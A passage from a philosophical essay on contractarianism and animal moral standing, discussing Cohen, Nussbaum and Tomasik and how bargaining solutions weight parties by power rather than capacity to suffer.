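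Contractarians hold that moral rules are the ones self-interested people would have reason to agree to. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, argues that people could agree to give some animals moral standing. He distinguishes primary standing, which belongs to those who can agree to mutual restraint, from secondary standing, which the agreement can extend to others. Infants have secondary standing, so a duty to an infant doesn't depend on whether the infant can return it, and the same could be true of an animal. The parties to the agreement would then owe consideration to the animal itself, not just to its owner.

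Other contractarians disagree about what status animals can have. Jan Narveson thinks they have at most an indirect status, for example as somebody's property. At the other extreme, C. Tucker and C. MacDonald argue that many animals can agree to restraint and so can be parties to the contract. Cohen finds little convincing evidence of such agreement. Even a dog that has learned not to bite has presumably not agreed to any general rules.

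Cohen's approach is the most promising of these, but it gives animals a rather insecure standing. He expects people to favour their own species and discount the welfare of some or all animals. An animal's standing can vary in how many people have duties to it, which of its interests they must consider and how strictly they must do so. All of this can change with the people or their circumstances. If the animals' advocates have too little bargaining power, the others will have no reason to accept rules that protect animals.

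He illustrates the lower end with the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes. Even if people owe nothing to the lizard itself, they could agree to forbid its needless destruction because they want the medicine. The rule would protect the lizard only until someone found a cheaper source.

Martha Nussbaum rejects this starting point for relations between people too. In a text published by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), she argues that we can't adequately explain global justice as a contract for mutual advantage between similarly placed parties. She would start from what every human being needs to live a richly human life, and would make fellowship one of the purposes of cooperation. A very poor country would then have a claim on a rich one even if it had nothing to trade. An analogous account for animals would have to start from what each species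 needs, regardless of its bargaining power.

### Who gets to add the animals?

Including the powerless can look like cheating to the people who have to agree to it, even though it may seem the obvious correction. Tomasik gives an example from his disagreement with conservationists. Setting aside possible harm to global stability, he thinks reducing plant growth, and with it the number of wild animals an area can support, would probably be good for wild animals in the long run because so many of them suffer. Conservationists reply that the intrinsic value of nature outweighs the animals' pain.

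If we consider only Tomasik's side and the conservationists, we might look for a policy halfway between their views. Tomasik proposes also counting the animals that predators eat alive. If each animal counted as much as a person, the animals would outnumber the conservationists so heavily that the case for wilderness would become negligible. For example, if each side had one person, adding 1,000 animals to Tomasik's side would change the count from 1–1 to 1,001–1.

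Tomasik expects the conservationists to complain that he has rigged the procedure in his own favour. They might also claim that nature itself prefers to remain undisturbed, and that this preference is strong enough to outweigh the suffering of quintillions of animals. He can ask why anyone should believe in such a preference. But he has added animals as voters on his side and decided how they would vote, which the conservationists can question too. A gazelle's struggle is good evidence that it doesn't want a lion to eat it, but much weaker evidence that it would prefer a world with fewer gazelles.

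Leaving the animals out is hardly neutral either, since it lets the conservationists ignore those who suffer most from the policy. The two sides could probably compromise more easily by bargaining only with each other, and both would have reason to keep the agreement, but it would be easier partly because the animals were excluded. An equal-say rule would give the animals a say, provided that someone first persuaded the people in power to use a list of agents that included them.

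### What power measures

Tomasik's objection to bargaining is about who gets left out. There is also a problem when every party can bargain.

Suppose the cookie-eater and the agent facing torture must agree on who gets help, and can use a lottery to decide. If each would get its worst outcome without an agreement, Nash's solution gives them equal chances. If the cookie-eater could instead secure its 63rd cookie 40 per cent of the time without an agreement, its chance in the lottery rises to 70 per cent, leaving the other agent a 30 per cent chance of escaping torture. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result. Bargaining can therefore give the cookie more weight than the torture, whereas range normalisation weighted them equally.

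This is because researchers reduce a negotiation to the payoffs the parties could achieve together and the payoffs they get if they disagree (Kibris 2008). These payoffs don't reflect how complex a party's mind is or how intensely it feels, except where these affect its choices or its fallback. Instead of these differences, bargaining uses what each agent could get without the others' agreement, whereas an equal-say rule gives every agent on the list equal influence.

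Bargaining does exclude the light switch, which can neither make nor refuse an offer. A critic who thinks it absurd to give a switch as much weight as a man may prefer bargaining for that reason. But the hen cannot bargain either, so she gets no weight of her own, although she can suffer. If a company counts as an agent, it can make and refuse offers, and it may have a very strong fallback. It could therefore negotiate a larger share than most people, even if it has no experiences.
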